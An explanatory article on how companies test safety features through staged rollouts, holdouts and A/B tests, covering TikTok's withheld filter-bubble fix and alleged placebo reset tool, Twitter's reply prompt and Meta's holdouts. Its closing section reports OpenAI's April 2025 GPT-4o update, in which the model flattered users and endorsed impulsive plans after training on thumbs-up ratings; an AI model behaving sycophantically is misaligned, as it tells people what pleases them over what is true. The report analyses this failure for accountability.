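# Safety features released through staged platform experiments, and whether outsiders can verify their effects

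## What is a staged rollout, and how does an experiment measure a safety feature?

In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a growing share of a product's users instead of to everyone at once. Software companies release most changes this way, including safety features. These are changes meant to reduce harm to users, such as a filter for abusive messages, a warning, a parental control, or a safer model behind a chatbot. While only some users have the feature, the company can compare them with the users who don't and estimate the feature's effect. If the company assigns users to the two groups at random, the comparison is called an A/B test.

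These tests are routine. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were each running more than 20,000 a year by 2020. Counting methods differ, though, and one feature released to 1%, then 5%, then 10% of users can count as three tests. AI companies run them too. OpenAI announced in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (September 2025) that it was buying Statsig, the A/B testing platform it already relied on.

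Companies test because promising ideas often fail. Kohavi and colleagues report that in about two-thirds of the experiments at those three firms, the idea did not improve the metric it was meant to improve. There is no obvious reason why safety ideas should do better. In *Experimentation in Trust & Safety*, a talk about Google's testing platform for moderation tools, Arnesen (2024) said A/B tests are necessary to isolate the causal effect of a safety change, but acknowledged that they raise ethical and privacy problems.

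### From a switch in the code to full release

Suppose a video app with 10 million teenage users builds a filter that hides abusive replies to their posts. The engineers ship the filter's code to everyone but wrap it in a feature flag, a switch that turns the new code on or off for each user while the app is running. Hodgson (2017) explains in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* that flags let a team change how a product behaves without changing its code. When the flag is set to 0%, no users have the filter.

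Staff and volunteer testers often get a new feature first. *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation*, a guide by Microsoft's experimentation team, recommends such a trial to catch major faults, but warns against assuming that the public will respond as the staff did.

The engineers then set the flag to 1%. Software runs each user's ID through a hash function, a formula whose output looks random but is always the same for the same ID. If the outputs range from 0 to 100, the about 100,000 teenagers whose output is below 1 get the filter. The rest keep the old version and form the control group. Raising the flag to 10% adds another 900,000 teenagers and removes none of the first 100,000. Spotify's *What is a Rollout?* describes the company's system in these terms. If the filter breaks something, the engineers set the flag back to 0%, which takes seconds at Spotify.

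The 1% stage exists to limit damage. Large platforms compute a first scorecard within minutes, and their software can stop a bad experiment with no human involved. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, set out the rule that LinkedIn used for widening a release. They define the risk of going to a share *q* of users as

R(*q*) = |δ| × *r* × *q*

where δ is the relative change in some figure the company cares about and *r* is the share of activity that the feature touches at all. If the filter cuts posting by 4% among the half of users it touches, showing it to 10% of users carries a risk of 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.002. The release may widen if that number is below a limit fixed in advance. (LinkedIn put a floor under *r* and *q*, so that a severe fault counts as risky even when it reaches few people.)

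The rule favours speed. It accepts up to a 20% chance of widening a release whose risk is too high, but only a 1% chance of wrongly stopping an acceptable one, because LinkedIn trusted its systems to catch bad experiments quickly. If seven days pass without a verdict, the release goes ahead. Getting past the first stages therefore shows little more than that no glaring fault appeared.

Measurement comes later and needs bigger groups. If a fraction *q* of users has the feature and the rest do not, the variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is smallest when *q* is one half. At 10% or 90% the variance is nearly three times as large, and at 1% it is about 25 times as large. Xu and colleagues therefore advise moving quickly to 50% and staying there for at least a week, since a one-day test over-represents heavy users. A company worried about its filter might still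 measure at 10% and accept less precision. By 90%, the company is mostly checking that its servers can handle the load.

After that, the company raises the flag to 100% or nearly 100%. It may keep a control group, called a holdout, of 2% of teenagers on the old version for some months after everyone else has the filter.

### The treatment effect

The quantity that all this machinery estimates is the treatment effect:

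treatment effect = mean outcome with the feature − mean outcome without it

For the filter, the outcome is 1 for a teenager who saw at least one abusive reply during the week and 0 for one who saw none. The mean outcome is the share of teenagers who saw abuse.

Each teenager might have one outcome with the filter and another without it, but nobody can observe both, so the missing outcome has to be estimated from other teenagers. If the company had let teenagers choose whether to switch the filter on, those who did might well have been the ones already receiving the most abuse. They could have kept seeing more abuse than their peers even if the filter worked, and simply comparing the two groups would then have made it look harmful.

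Random assignment removes this problem because the hash takes no account of who anyone is. In large groups, heavy users, popular posters and people in the middle of a feud end up on both sides in about equal proportions, and so do people who differ in ways that nobody thought to measure. Both groups also live through the same weeks of news and school holidays. What the control group experienced is then a fair estimate of what the treated group would have experienced without the filter, and the difference that remains is due to the filter or to chance. (This also assumes that one user's version does not affect what happens to users on the other, a problem known as interference.)

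Random assignment can go wrong, so companies check it. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test that was designed to split users equally but ended with 821,588 in the control group and 815,482 in the treated group. Although the imbalance is small, chance would produce one that large only about twice in a million tries, so the system discards the result.

The control group must also have the old product. Microsoft News once tested a minor change to its page, and a configuration error removed the search box for both treated and control users. User satisfaction fell sharply in both groups, so comparing them did not reveal the problem. Microsoft found the error only by comparing the treated users with ordinary users outside the experiment.

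### One percentage point, or 25%

Suppose that after two weeks at the 10% stage, 360,000 of the 9 million control users (4.0%) and 30,000 of the 1 million treated users (3.0%) have seen an abusive reply in the past week. The absolute reduction is 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 percentage point. The relative reduction is the absolute reduction divided by the control group's rate, or 1.0 / 4.0 = 25%.

Suppose a filter reduces the share of teenagers who see abuse in a given week from 4% to 3%. A company can correctly say that the filter cuts exposure to abuse by 25% or that it spares one teenager in a hundred. The first figure sounds more impressive, and the company can publish it without the second. If the platform has 10 million teenage users, the company could also say that the filter protects 100,000 teenagers a week. The 25% figure alone doesn't show how common the harm was. A fall from 0.04% to 0.03%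 is also a 25% cut, but it spares only one teenager in ten thousand.

The company can also make a feature's side effects look smaller by reporting the absolute change instead of the relative one. Suppose the filter hides some friendly replies by mistake, and the share of teenagers who lose one rises from 0.5% to 1.0%. The company can report an increase of half a percentage point rather than say that the share doubled.

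Readers respond differently to relative and absolute figures. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 57% of patients would choose a medicine when its benefit was given in relative terms, but only 15% when the same benefit was given in absolute terms. The paper's own experiment used a live BBC News story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version reported a 50% lower risk, and the other reported a fall from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. When asked for the underlying risks, readers of the relative version were typically off by 11 percentage points on the higher one, while readers of the absolute version typically remembered it exactly. The design explains part of that gap, because the first group had to guess numbers that the second had read. But anyone who reads "25% less abuse" in a company's announcement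 also has to guess the underlying rates.

In medicine, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends giving both the absolute and the relative effect for yes-or-no outcomes. Its extension, *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, explains that a relative figure alone can overstate an effect when the outcome is rare, as many of the worst online harms are. Reviews have found that only 8% to 20% of trial reports give both, according to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*.

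### Launch test, holdout, or before and after

A claim that a feature reduced harm by some percentage can rest on quite different comparisons.

A company runs a launch test to help it decide whether to release a feature. The test usually lasts a week or two, which is long enough to detect an immediate reaction.

A holdout is a group of users who go without a feature after the company has launched it, so that the company can measure whether its effect changes over time. Spotify's *What is a Holdback?*, which calls the group a holdback, gives its usual size as 1% to 5% of users. Effects change because users get bored with a new feature or take months to discover what it is for, and abusers may learn to write around a filter. In Spotify's example, a feature raises a metric by 3% in a two-week test but by only 1% three months later. Because people in the holdout go without something the company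 already believes to be better, Spotify advises setting an end date and keeping to it. Missing an improvement to a search page does little harm, but the harm is harder to dismiss when the feature protects people, as with the holdout that TikTok called a backtest.

A before-and-after comparison has no control group. Suppose the company releases the filter to everyone on 1 October and compares October with September. It finds that 5.0% of teenagers saw abuse in September and 3.0% in October, a fall of 40%. If a control group would have shown 4.0% in October, half of that fall had nothing to do with the filter, but the company would have no way to know.

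In October 2025, the social network Bluesky began detecting toxic replies and putting them behind an extra click. Daily reports of anti-social behaviour then fell by about 79%, according to its transparency report for the year (Bluesky, 2026). Bluesky described the change as an experiment, but it reported only a drop after the launch, without a control group for comparison. Other changes happened at about the same time, including new community guidelines in October and a new system of penalties in November. Bluesky also replaced a reporting menu of 6 broad categories with one of 39 specific reasons and moved what had been "anti-social behaviour" under harassment, so some complaints may have been filed under a different heading.

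A drop of 79% is large, and the filter may well account for most of it, but its exact share is unknown. A holdout of a few per cent of users would have made that share much clearer. In its *2025 Transparency Report Overview*, Bluesky also says it "dramatically reduced toxic content", but the 79% is a drop in user reports. People report fewer toxic replies when they see fewer of them. Seeing fewer is a real benefit to them, but the number of toxic replies that people wrote could have stayed the same.

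### Why companies release features quietly

Most people never notice they are in an A/B test, as *Use of Patient-Specific Information for Randomization in Clinical Research* mentions in passing. Companies rely on the general permission in their terms of service instead of asking each user.

Companies most readily cite caution as their reason for staged rollouts. If a filter has a fault, it is better for 100,000 teenagers to encounter it than 10 million. This is a good argument for releasing a feature in stages but a weak one for doing so without telling the public, because a company can announce a staged rollout. In July 2025, YouTube said it would start estimating the ages of "a small set of users" in the United States to apply its protections for teenagers, and would monitor the results before expanding. It also listed the protections and explained how an adult could correct a mistaken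 estimate. Brooks (2025), in *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens*, announced the same approach for Google's products generally.

A better reason for not telling users about a test is that knowing about it could change their behavior. Teenagers who know they have a new filter may post more boldly or look for what it hides, and those who know they lack it may complain or leave. The test would then measure the effect of the news along with the effect of the filter. Secrecy also makes it harder for abusers to learn what triggers the filter and change their spelling to avoid it. Neither reason prevents a company from publishing its results after the test, at least if it leaves out details that would help abusers.

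A finding that a product harms people, or that a much-praised protection does nothing, would embarrass a company as much after the test as during it. In *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency*, Thorburn, Stray and Bengani (2024) call for far more experimental evidence to be made public, but warn that forcing companies to disclose results could discourage them from studying their effects on society.

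### The company, the user and the outsider

The company holds the assignment log, a record of which version each user had and when, along with the outcomes for both groups. It also knows how many other tests it ran and which results it chose not to announce.

A user sees only one version of the product. A teenager who sees no abusive replies this week cannot tell whether the filter hid them or nobody wrote any. A teenager without the filter may be in a control group or a holdout, or the feature may be unfinished. *Feature Flag* describes how engineers hide unfinished work behind the same kind of flag.

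Outsiders such as researchers, journalists, regulators and parents usually have only the company's announcement. Thorburn and colleagues write that large platforms run hundreds of experiments a week but rarely publish the results, and that only their employees and an occasional academic partner can run one. The University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) makes the same point about a study of Facebook and Instagram: the clean method is a randomised experiment inside the platform, "and only the platform can run one". An outsider who reads that a filter cut abuse by 25% therefore depends on the company to disclose the underlying rates of 4.0% and 3.0%, and whether there was a control group.

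## Is it acceptable to withhold a safety feature from some users to measure it?

In a holdout, a company deliberately withholds a safety feature from some users. Companies rarely disclose these holdouts, so public debate about them relies on a few cases, mainly one at TikTok. That case became public in August 2026, when Bloomberg reported on a confidential internal review that TikTok had handed over in litigation.

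### TikTok's filter-bubble holdout

TikTok's algorithm chooses videos by predicting what each user will want to watch, so someone who lingers on sad videos may eventually see little else. TikTok's staff called this a filter bubble. In 2021 the company changed the algorithm to break up runs of similar videos on themes such as loneliness or extreme dieting, and that December it announced that it was testing ways to do so. It did not announce that it would withhold the change from about 10% of its US users, or roughly 15 million people, an omission that Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal later criticized in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026). TikTok called the experiment a backtest. It ran for up to a year, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"*.

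One member of the group was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from Bayport, New York. Carville (2026) reports in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* that TikTok randomly selected his account on 25 January 2022. He died by suicide in February.

TikTok reviewed his account in March 2023, after Bloomberg Businessweek asked the company about teenage safety. The 14-page review covers the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. About 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but broke no rules. Nearly 10%, or about 750 videos, broke TikTok's rules on the normalisation of suicide or self-harm, according to *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026). The reviewers explained that the company's "filter bubble prevention strategies did not take effect on this user by design".

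These figures describe what TikTok showed him. They don't show what the feature would have prevented, because nobody observed what his feed would have looked like with it. Users who had the new algorithm probably saw depressing videos too, as the technology blog Pixel Envy concedes in *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*. The roughly 750 rule-breaking videos are a separate failure, since TikTok's moderators should have removed them for everyone.

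TikTok could estimate the difference in exposure by comparing teenagers in the holdout with teenagers outside it who had similar viewing histories beforehand, but it has published no such comparison. Even a large difference would not show why one person died, because suicide rarely has a single cause. Chase's parents sued TikTok for wrongful death in 2023. A judge dismissed the case in 2025 under Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and an appeal is pending.

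It is also unclear whether people in the holdout lost a protection or never had it. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports that TikTok acknowledged in a court filing that it ran tests in which some users "continued to receive the original experience", but Carville writes that the company switched the safeguard off for 10% of users. Taking away a protection someone already has seems worse than being slow to provide it, although the person's feed may end up the same.

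### Why the group was so large

The reviewers explained the group's size as "a delicate balance" between keeping users safe and being able to measure how the feature affected daily active users and other core metrics. They recommended shrinking future control groups to less than 1% of users and ending the tests after seven days. They noted that even a 1% group would leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the update. (This implies about 180 million US users, whereas the estimate of 15 million was based on 150 million, perhaps because the two totals refer to different dates.) TikTok says that the 2022 test was routine and that it has since refined its testing.

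The recommended change would reduce unprotected use by a factor of more than 400. Withholding a protection from 15 million people for a year results in about 5.5 billion days of unprotected use, compared with about 13 million days if it is withheld from 1.8 million people for a week.

TikTok did not need millions of people to test whether the feature broke up harmful runs of videos. Suppose that 4% of users without the feature hit such a run in a given week, compared with 3% of users with it. With a control group of only 15,000, the standard error of the comparison (the typical size of its random error) would be about 0.16 percentage points. The one-point difference is about six times that, so the experiment would be very unlikely to miss it.

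Small changes in engagement are much harder to detect. Suppose 60% of users open the app on a given day. TikTok could reliably detect a change in that share as small as about 0.11 percentage points with 1.5 million people in the control group, or about 0.04 points with 15 million. On a platform of 150 million people, the difference between those two thresholds is about 100,000 daily users, enough to matter for advertising revenue.

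A very large control group can also be useful for safety if the harm is rare. An outcome that affects one person in 100,000 each year would produce about 150 cases among 15 million people and only 15 among 1.5 million. But there is no public evidence that TikTok used the holdout to count rare harms, and the only metric named in the published extracts of the review is daily active users.

### The Algo Refresh placebo tests

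New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has accused TikTok of a second kind of experiment. She sued the company in 2024 and in August 2026 added allegations about Algo Refresh, a tool for users who want to reset their recommendations and escape unwanted videos. A judge had the allegations unsealed on 7 October, and *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026) summarises them. According to the lawsuit, in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of people who switched the tool on, including teenagers and children, a "ghost" version that did nothing, while they believed they had reset their feeds. TikTok then allegedly compared them with users of the working version to see how long each group stayed on the app and how advertising revenue changed. The state also alleges that the working version changed recommendations only temporarily, although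 TikTok told users it would reset them.

According to the lawsuit, a product manager for digital well-being objected at the time, writing in an internal chat that the feature was about transparency and control and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that".

TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations in court. It told reporters that, like most companies, it regularly tests new products and features to see how they work in the real world. It did not say in that statement whether users who asked for a reset received a fake one. The company also denies that its tests make the platform less safe for users who keep the original version.

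There is a good scientific reason to use a placebo here. People who press a reset button are probably unhappier with their feeds than people who don't, so a fair test has to assign people at random after they press it. If the button does nothing for half of them, researchers can separate the effect of the new recommendations from the effect of believing that something has changed.

Patients in a drug trial, however, know that they may get a placebo and have agreed to it. New York alleges that TikTok's users did not know. Some of them were presumably trying to change feeds they had noticed were bad for them. A person who thinks the reset has worked has less reason to block topics, ask a parent for help or delete the app. Someone who presses the button and sees the same videos come back might also conclude that nothing can be done. The users in the filter-bubble holdout at least were not falsely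 assured about their own feeds. If the allegations are true, the placebo tests were harder to justify than the holdout, even though they involved thousands of people instead of millions.

TikTok could have measured the tool in other ways, such as by telling users that a reset might take up to a week and randomly varying the delay. It could not then have isolated the effect of belief, but doing so matters much less than learning whether the tool works.

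### The senators' questions

Blackburn and Blumenthal wrote to TikTok on 19 August 2026 about the filter-bubble holdout, and gave the company until 1 September to answer 13 questions. Several of these ask for what a published trial would normally report:

- when each experiment began and ended, and what it was for;
- how many users, and how many minors of each age, were in each group, and how TikTok chose them;
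- every metric that TikTok used, including watch time and advertising revenue;
- the complete results, including any difference in exposure to harmful content between the groups.

The senators also asked for the unredacted review, with its drafts and underlying data. They asked who approved the holdout or knew of it, when the two chief executives they addressed learned of it, and why TikTok let minors into the control group. They also asked whether anyone had assessed the risk beforehand, what evidence the company already had that repeated exposure could harm people, and how far the plans had got by 26 October 2021, when TikTok testified at a Senate hearing on children's safety.

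The senators also ask about tests beyond this experiment. They want TikTok to list every US test since January 2019 in which it withheld, delayed or weakened a protection, and to give the number of people in such tests since January 2021. They also want it to identify any test that still withholds a protection from minors to measure a business metric, and to say whether it has ever dropped or significantly changed a safety feature because the feature might reduce engagement or growth.

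No reply from TikTok appears to be public, and the company did not respond when Bloomberg asked about the letter. Bloomberg Businessweek published the review in early September, according to Cretalive's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek news report whose headline describes the review as a document that TikTok did not want two senators to see. On 27 August, TikTok had withdrawn from a public roundtable with a House committee about the security of its US business. Levine's *TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions* (2026) reports that, according to the committee's chairman, the company gave child-safety litigation as its reason. The roundtable was on a different subject, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of how TikTok would answer the letter.

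Congress had failed to learn about the holdout once before. In written answers to lawmakers in May 2023, two months after the review, TikTok said it did not believe its platform had caused users to take their own lives. The Next Web notes that the answers did not mention the backtest.

### Meta's shorter holdouts

Meta also withholds protections to measure them, within published limits. On an undated page about its testing, Meta says it leaves a small subset of violating posts up for at most seven days before enforcing its rules on them. It compares the results with those for posts it acted on immediately. It never delays action on the most severe violations, such as child exploitation imagery.

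Meta does not disclose the number of posts, the results, or whether teenagers see the posts. Most posts get the bulk of their views early, so a hateful post left up for seven days may already have reached nearly everyone it ever would.

Still, Meta's design limits the burden on any one person. It withholds the protection from some posts, so the extra exposure is spread across everyone who sees them. In TikTok's experiment, the same users went without the protection every day for as long as they stayed in the holdout group.

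TikTok could not have copied Meta's method exactly, because TikTok's feature was meant to stop harmful videos from accumulating in one person's feed, and measuring that requires tracking the same people over time. But TikTok could have set a time limit and excluded the most dangerous material. Its own reviewers later recommended a seven-day limit, the same as Meta's. A former leader in TikTok's trust and safety team, who worked there during the test, told Bloomberg that the control group was too large and should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos.

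But a seven-day limit could miss much of what the feature does, because some effects take longer to appear. A filter bubble, for example, may form over several weeks. Companies keep holdouts for months to measure these slower effects.

### Why have a control group at all?

Many plausible ideas do not work, including about two-thirds of those Microsoft has tested. If a company gives a safety feature to everyone at once, it may never learn that the feature is useless, and it can keep citing the feature as proof that it takes safety seriously. For example, the senators' own letter refers to documents from a Kentucky lawsuit that, by the senators' account, indicated TikTok executives knew some safety tools were ineffective but valued them as talking points.

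Protections can also do harm, in which case the people who go without them are better off. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predict sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared some of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported 63 deaths among the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide and 26 among the 743 who took the placebo.

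TikTok's feature could conceivably have backfired as well. Most of the sad videos in the review broke no rules, and such videos can include people describing how they got through a bad time, which some viewers find helpful. A user who stops seeing them might search for something worse. This is speculation, but the company could not have ruled out that harm without a comparison.

Defenders can also argue that people judge holdouts inconsistently. If TikTok had never built the feature, all of its US users would have kept the old feed, and nobody would have called that an experiment. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) studied this reaction in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In one scenario, a hospital director wants staff to follow safety precautions and can print them on staff badges or hang up posters. Each participant judged a director who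 either chose badges for everyone, chose posters for everyone, or randomly assigned patients to staff with one or the other and compared the results. Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, people often rated such experiments as inappropriate even though they found either policy acceptable when imposed on everyone untested, and relevant professionals shared this aversion.

This finding explains some of the anger at A/B tests, but it is a weak defense of TikTok because the policies in those studies were unobjectionable on their own. Many people would object to a company that had a working protection against runs of suicide-related videos and gave it to no one. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020), in *Critical Condition*, also dispute the general finding. In their studies of corporate experiments, people disliked an experiment only about as much as the worst policy it tested. If that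 is right, the public objects to TikTok's holdout mostly because of the feed the control group received.

An earlier scandal shows how much public reaction to an experiment depends on disclosure. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some positive posts from some users' feeds and some negative posts from others', in an experiment covering 689,003 people. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word in every thousand. The effect was tiny, but the paper caused an international outcry because Facebook had tried to alter people's moods without asking them. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. The journal later published an expression of concern that the study may not have followed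 the usual principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow them.

TikTok's holdout was about 20 times larger than Facebook's experiment and lasted up to 50 times longer, and the people in it had far more at stake. It drew no protest for four years because the public did not know about it. A company comparing the two cases could easily conclude that Facebook's mistake was publishing its results.

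### What clinical trials would require

Doctors often test promising treatments by withholding them from some people, and medicine has rules for when they may do this. These rules do not bind a company running ordinary product tests. In the United States, the main federal regulations on human research apply to studies with federal funding, and separate rules cover drugs and medical devices. The medical rules still provide a standard for judging TikTok that was developed independently of it.

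A clinical trial should begin with uncertainty about which treatment is better. *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (Freedman, 1987) argues that this uncertainty has to exist among experts as a group. A doctor with a hunch may still enrol patients if informed colleagues disagree.

Pixel Envy argues that TikTok was already past this point. The blog points out that Google tries new features on a small group first, whereas TikTok gave its change to 90% of users, which suggests that it expected a benefit. The split is weaker evidence than it looks, because any holdout leaves most users on a version the company has already decided to release, and companies often release features that turn out not to work. (TikTok's holdout was still unusually large compared with Spotify's usual range of 1% to 5%.) TikTok could have believed that runs of harmful videos were dangerous without knowing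 whether its change would prevent them.

That kind of uncertainty could justify a holdout meant to resolve it. But the review's explanation is about measuring daily active users, and a company's uncertainty about its own traffic doesn't justify exposing someone to risk. It is legitimate to record engagement during a holdout, because a protection that drives teenagers to a less careful app may not protect them, and any business wants to know whether a feature reduces use of its product. But a drug company that already knew its drug worked could not keep patients on a placebo for a year to see how the drug affected its sales. TikTok has not said whether it would have considered withdrawing the safer feed if the feed had reduced engagement, a question Pixel Envy raises.

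Product tests differ most from clinical trials on consent. Trials tell patients that they are in a study but not which treatment they are getting, which deals with an objection companies may raise, that telling users about a test changes how they behave. TikTok could have told users that it sometimes delays new protections for a small group to measure their effects, and let them opt out. American rules let an ethics board waive consent if the research involves minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver. A holdout for a new search page would qualify easily, and one for a filter that hides rude replies might. It is hard to see how a board could treat months of unbroken exposure to suicide-related videos as minimal risk for teenagers. For children, the rules generally also require a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's own agreement.

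Trials also set rules in advance for stopping early. In the heart-drug trial, an independent monitoring board reviewed the deaths as they accumulated and had the two dangerous drugs withdrawn early. Software companies have automatic alarms that stop a bad experiment, but these mainly detect faults in the new version, while the people in danger in a safety holdout are using the old one. If TikTok's change was working as intended, the alarms would not have gone off, however badly the control group was faring. With 15 million people in that group, the company could have measured a substantial difference in exposure within days and ended the test.

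Trials can also withdraw a single patient whose condition gets worse. A platform could similarly switch the protection on for any account whose feed passes a set threshold of harmful themes. Analysts would still count that account in its original group, so the comparison would remain fair, though the measured effect would shrink because some of the control group would now have the feature. That seems a minor drawback for a feature of this kind. The rule would have protected the users with the most extreme feeds, and TikTok evidently could classify videos by theme, since its algorithm change depended on it.

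Someone outside the company also has to be able to say no to the experiment. An ethics board approves a trial before it starts, and the monitoring board can recommend ending it. There is no sign that any outside body examined TikTok's holdout. Internal scrutiny may also have been limited, since the former trust and safety leader said he had not known about the test.

A holdout could meet most of these requirements if it were small and brief, measured harm, removed people whose feeds became dangerous, and had oversight from an outside board. TikTok's holdout met none of them, as far as the public record shows, but that conclusion could change if TikTok answered the senators' questions about risk assessments and results.

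Minors pose the hardest problem. Leaving them out of control groups, as the former TikTok employee proposed, would protect them during the test, but then nobody would measure the feature in the group it was built for. Similarly, doctors for decades prescribed many drugs to children based on trials in adults. One option is to withhold the feature from a control group of adults only, then randomly assign every teenager a stricter or milder version. The company would learn which version protects teenagers better, but not how much either improves on having no protection, so a claim such as "reduces exposure by 25%" would have to rely on the adult data.

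## What can a company's own experiment show, and what can it miss?

A randomised experiment can show quite precisely how a feature changes whatever the company chose to measure. Whether that change is a safety benefit depends on what was measured, who was in the test and how long it ran. Twitter published the results of such experiments, a botched redaction exposed TikTok's, and OpenAI explained its own after a failure.

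### Twitter's prompt to reconsider

In early 2021, Twitter tested a prompt that asked people to think again before posting an offensive reply. When someone pressed "Reply", software scored the text, and if the score passed a threshold, the app offered to post, edit or delete the reply. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, who all worked for Twitter at the time, describe the six-week experiment in *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021). It covered 219,052 people writing in English. The first time someone wrote a reply that passed the threshold, Twitter randomly assigned them to see up to two prompts a day or none at all.

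People in the control group sent an average of 6.20 offensive replies during the experiment. Those who got the prompts sent 5.80, or 6.4% fewer. If the prompts did nothing, a gap that large would turn up about once in ten million experiments. The total number of replies did not change significantly, so there is no sign that the prompts discouraged people from replying.

After seeing the prompt, people posted 69% of the replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. The researchers read 100 of the edited replies and found 37 less offensive than the originals, 60 equally offensive and 3 more offensive. People who had seen a prompt also wrote fewer offensive drafts afterwards.

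The paper gives the underlying counts, so readers can check whether these pieces add up. Compared with the control group, the average person in the treated group wrote about 0.12 fewer replies that qualified for a prompt, cancelled about 0.17 and edited about 0.15 into something inoffensive. These total 0.44, close to the measured fall of 0.40. Readers can also catch a mistake in the paper's discussion, which puts the drop in people who wrote five or more offensive drafts at 20%. The counts are 9,450 in the control group and 8,232 in the treated group, a drop of 12.9%.

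One weakness is that Twitter used the same software to trigger the prompts and to count offensive replies. Someone who disguises a swear word with an asterisk may get under the threshold without being any kinder, and 18 of the 100 edits were of roughly this kind. Such edits make up about 4% of prompted replies. Even if the software missed all of them, they would explain only about a fifth of the fall in offensive replies, so the prompt did have an effect, though a modest one.

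### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In March 2023, TikTok announced a 60-minute daily screen-time limit for all accounts of users under 18. Teenagers who reach the limit can enter a passcode to continue. Keenan (2023), in *New features for teens and families on TikTok*, explained that this makes them actively decide to extend their time.

Kentucky sued TikTok in October 2024 and blacked out the confidential parts of its complaint. Kentucky Public Radio recovered the hidden text by copying and pasting it, and a judge then sealed the whole complaint (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024, *States probed TikTok for years*).

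According to the Kentucky Attorney General (2024), TikTok found in an experiment that the prompt cut teenagers' average time in the app by 92 seconds a day, or 1.4%, from 6,523 seconds (nearly 109 minutes) to 6,431.

Kentucky alleges that TikTok judged the tool by three success metrics, none of which was time spent. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". Time spent was instead a guardrail, a figure that a new feature must not worsen by more than a set amount. If teenagers had cut their time by more than 10%, TikTok would have revisited the design. Guardrails are normal in software testing because they catch features that accidentally drive users away, but this one applied to the quantity that most parents would expect a screen-time limit to reduce. For several other safety features, the state says, the guardrail was a 5% drop in minors' time. Associated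 Press' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* adds that, according to the complaint, an executive approved the 60-minute limit only if it had minimal impact on TikTok's "core metrics".

TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context", and said it stands by its safety features. It could also argue that the prompt was meant to make teenagers aware of how long they spent on the app, not to reduce that time. A product manager wrote almost exactly that about the company's screen-time tools, in a document the state quotes. But TikTok advertised the feature in the Washington Examiner as a "daily screen time limit of 60 mins", and a parent reading that would have expected it to cut use by more than 92 seconds. The Scott Circuit Court (2026) refused in February to dismiss the case.

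The public passages don't give the number of teenagers in the experiment, its length or its margin of error. It is also unclear whether there was a control group. Kentucky calls the test an experiment, but Allyn and colleagues describe the higher figure as the time teenagers spent "beforehand", which may mean the test only compared the same teenagers before and after the change.

### The GPT-4o update

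On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

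OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several ways the company had tested the update. Offline evaluations, which use prepared prompts outside real use, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations mainly covered how malicious people could misuse the model and how it answered questions on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of ordinary users in an A/B test and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between replies shown side by side, and their usage patterns.

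The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it.

The A/B test could not show that flattery was harmful because it measured only signs of approval. Someone who enjoys a compliment clicks thumbs-up, prefers the flattering reply to a plainer one and comes back the next day, so flattery improves all three measures. Testing ten times as many users would have measured the improvement more precisely and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

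OpenAI had also trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up from users, which it then counted as part of its test. During training, a model learns to produce replies that earn high scores, and for this update OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that this and other changes had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

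A separate test for sycophancy could have caught the problem. Evaluators can have a simulated user assert something false and count how often the model agrees. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process included no test for it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

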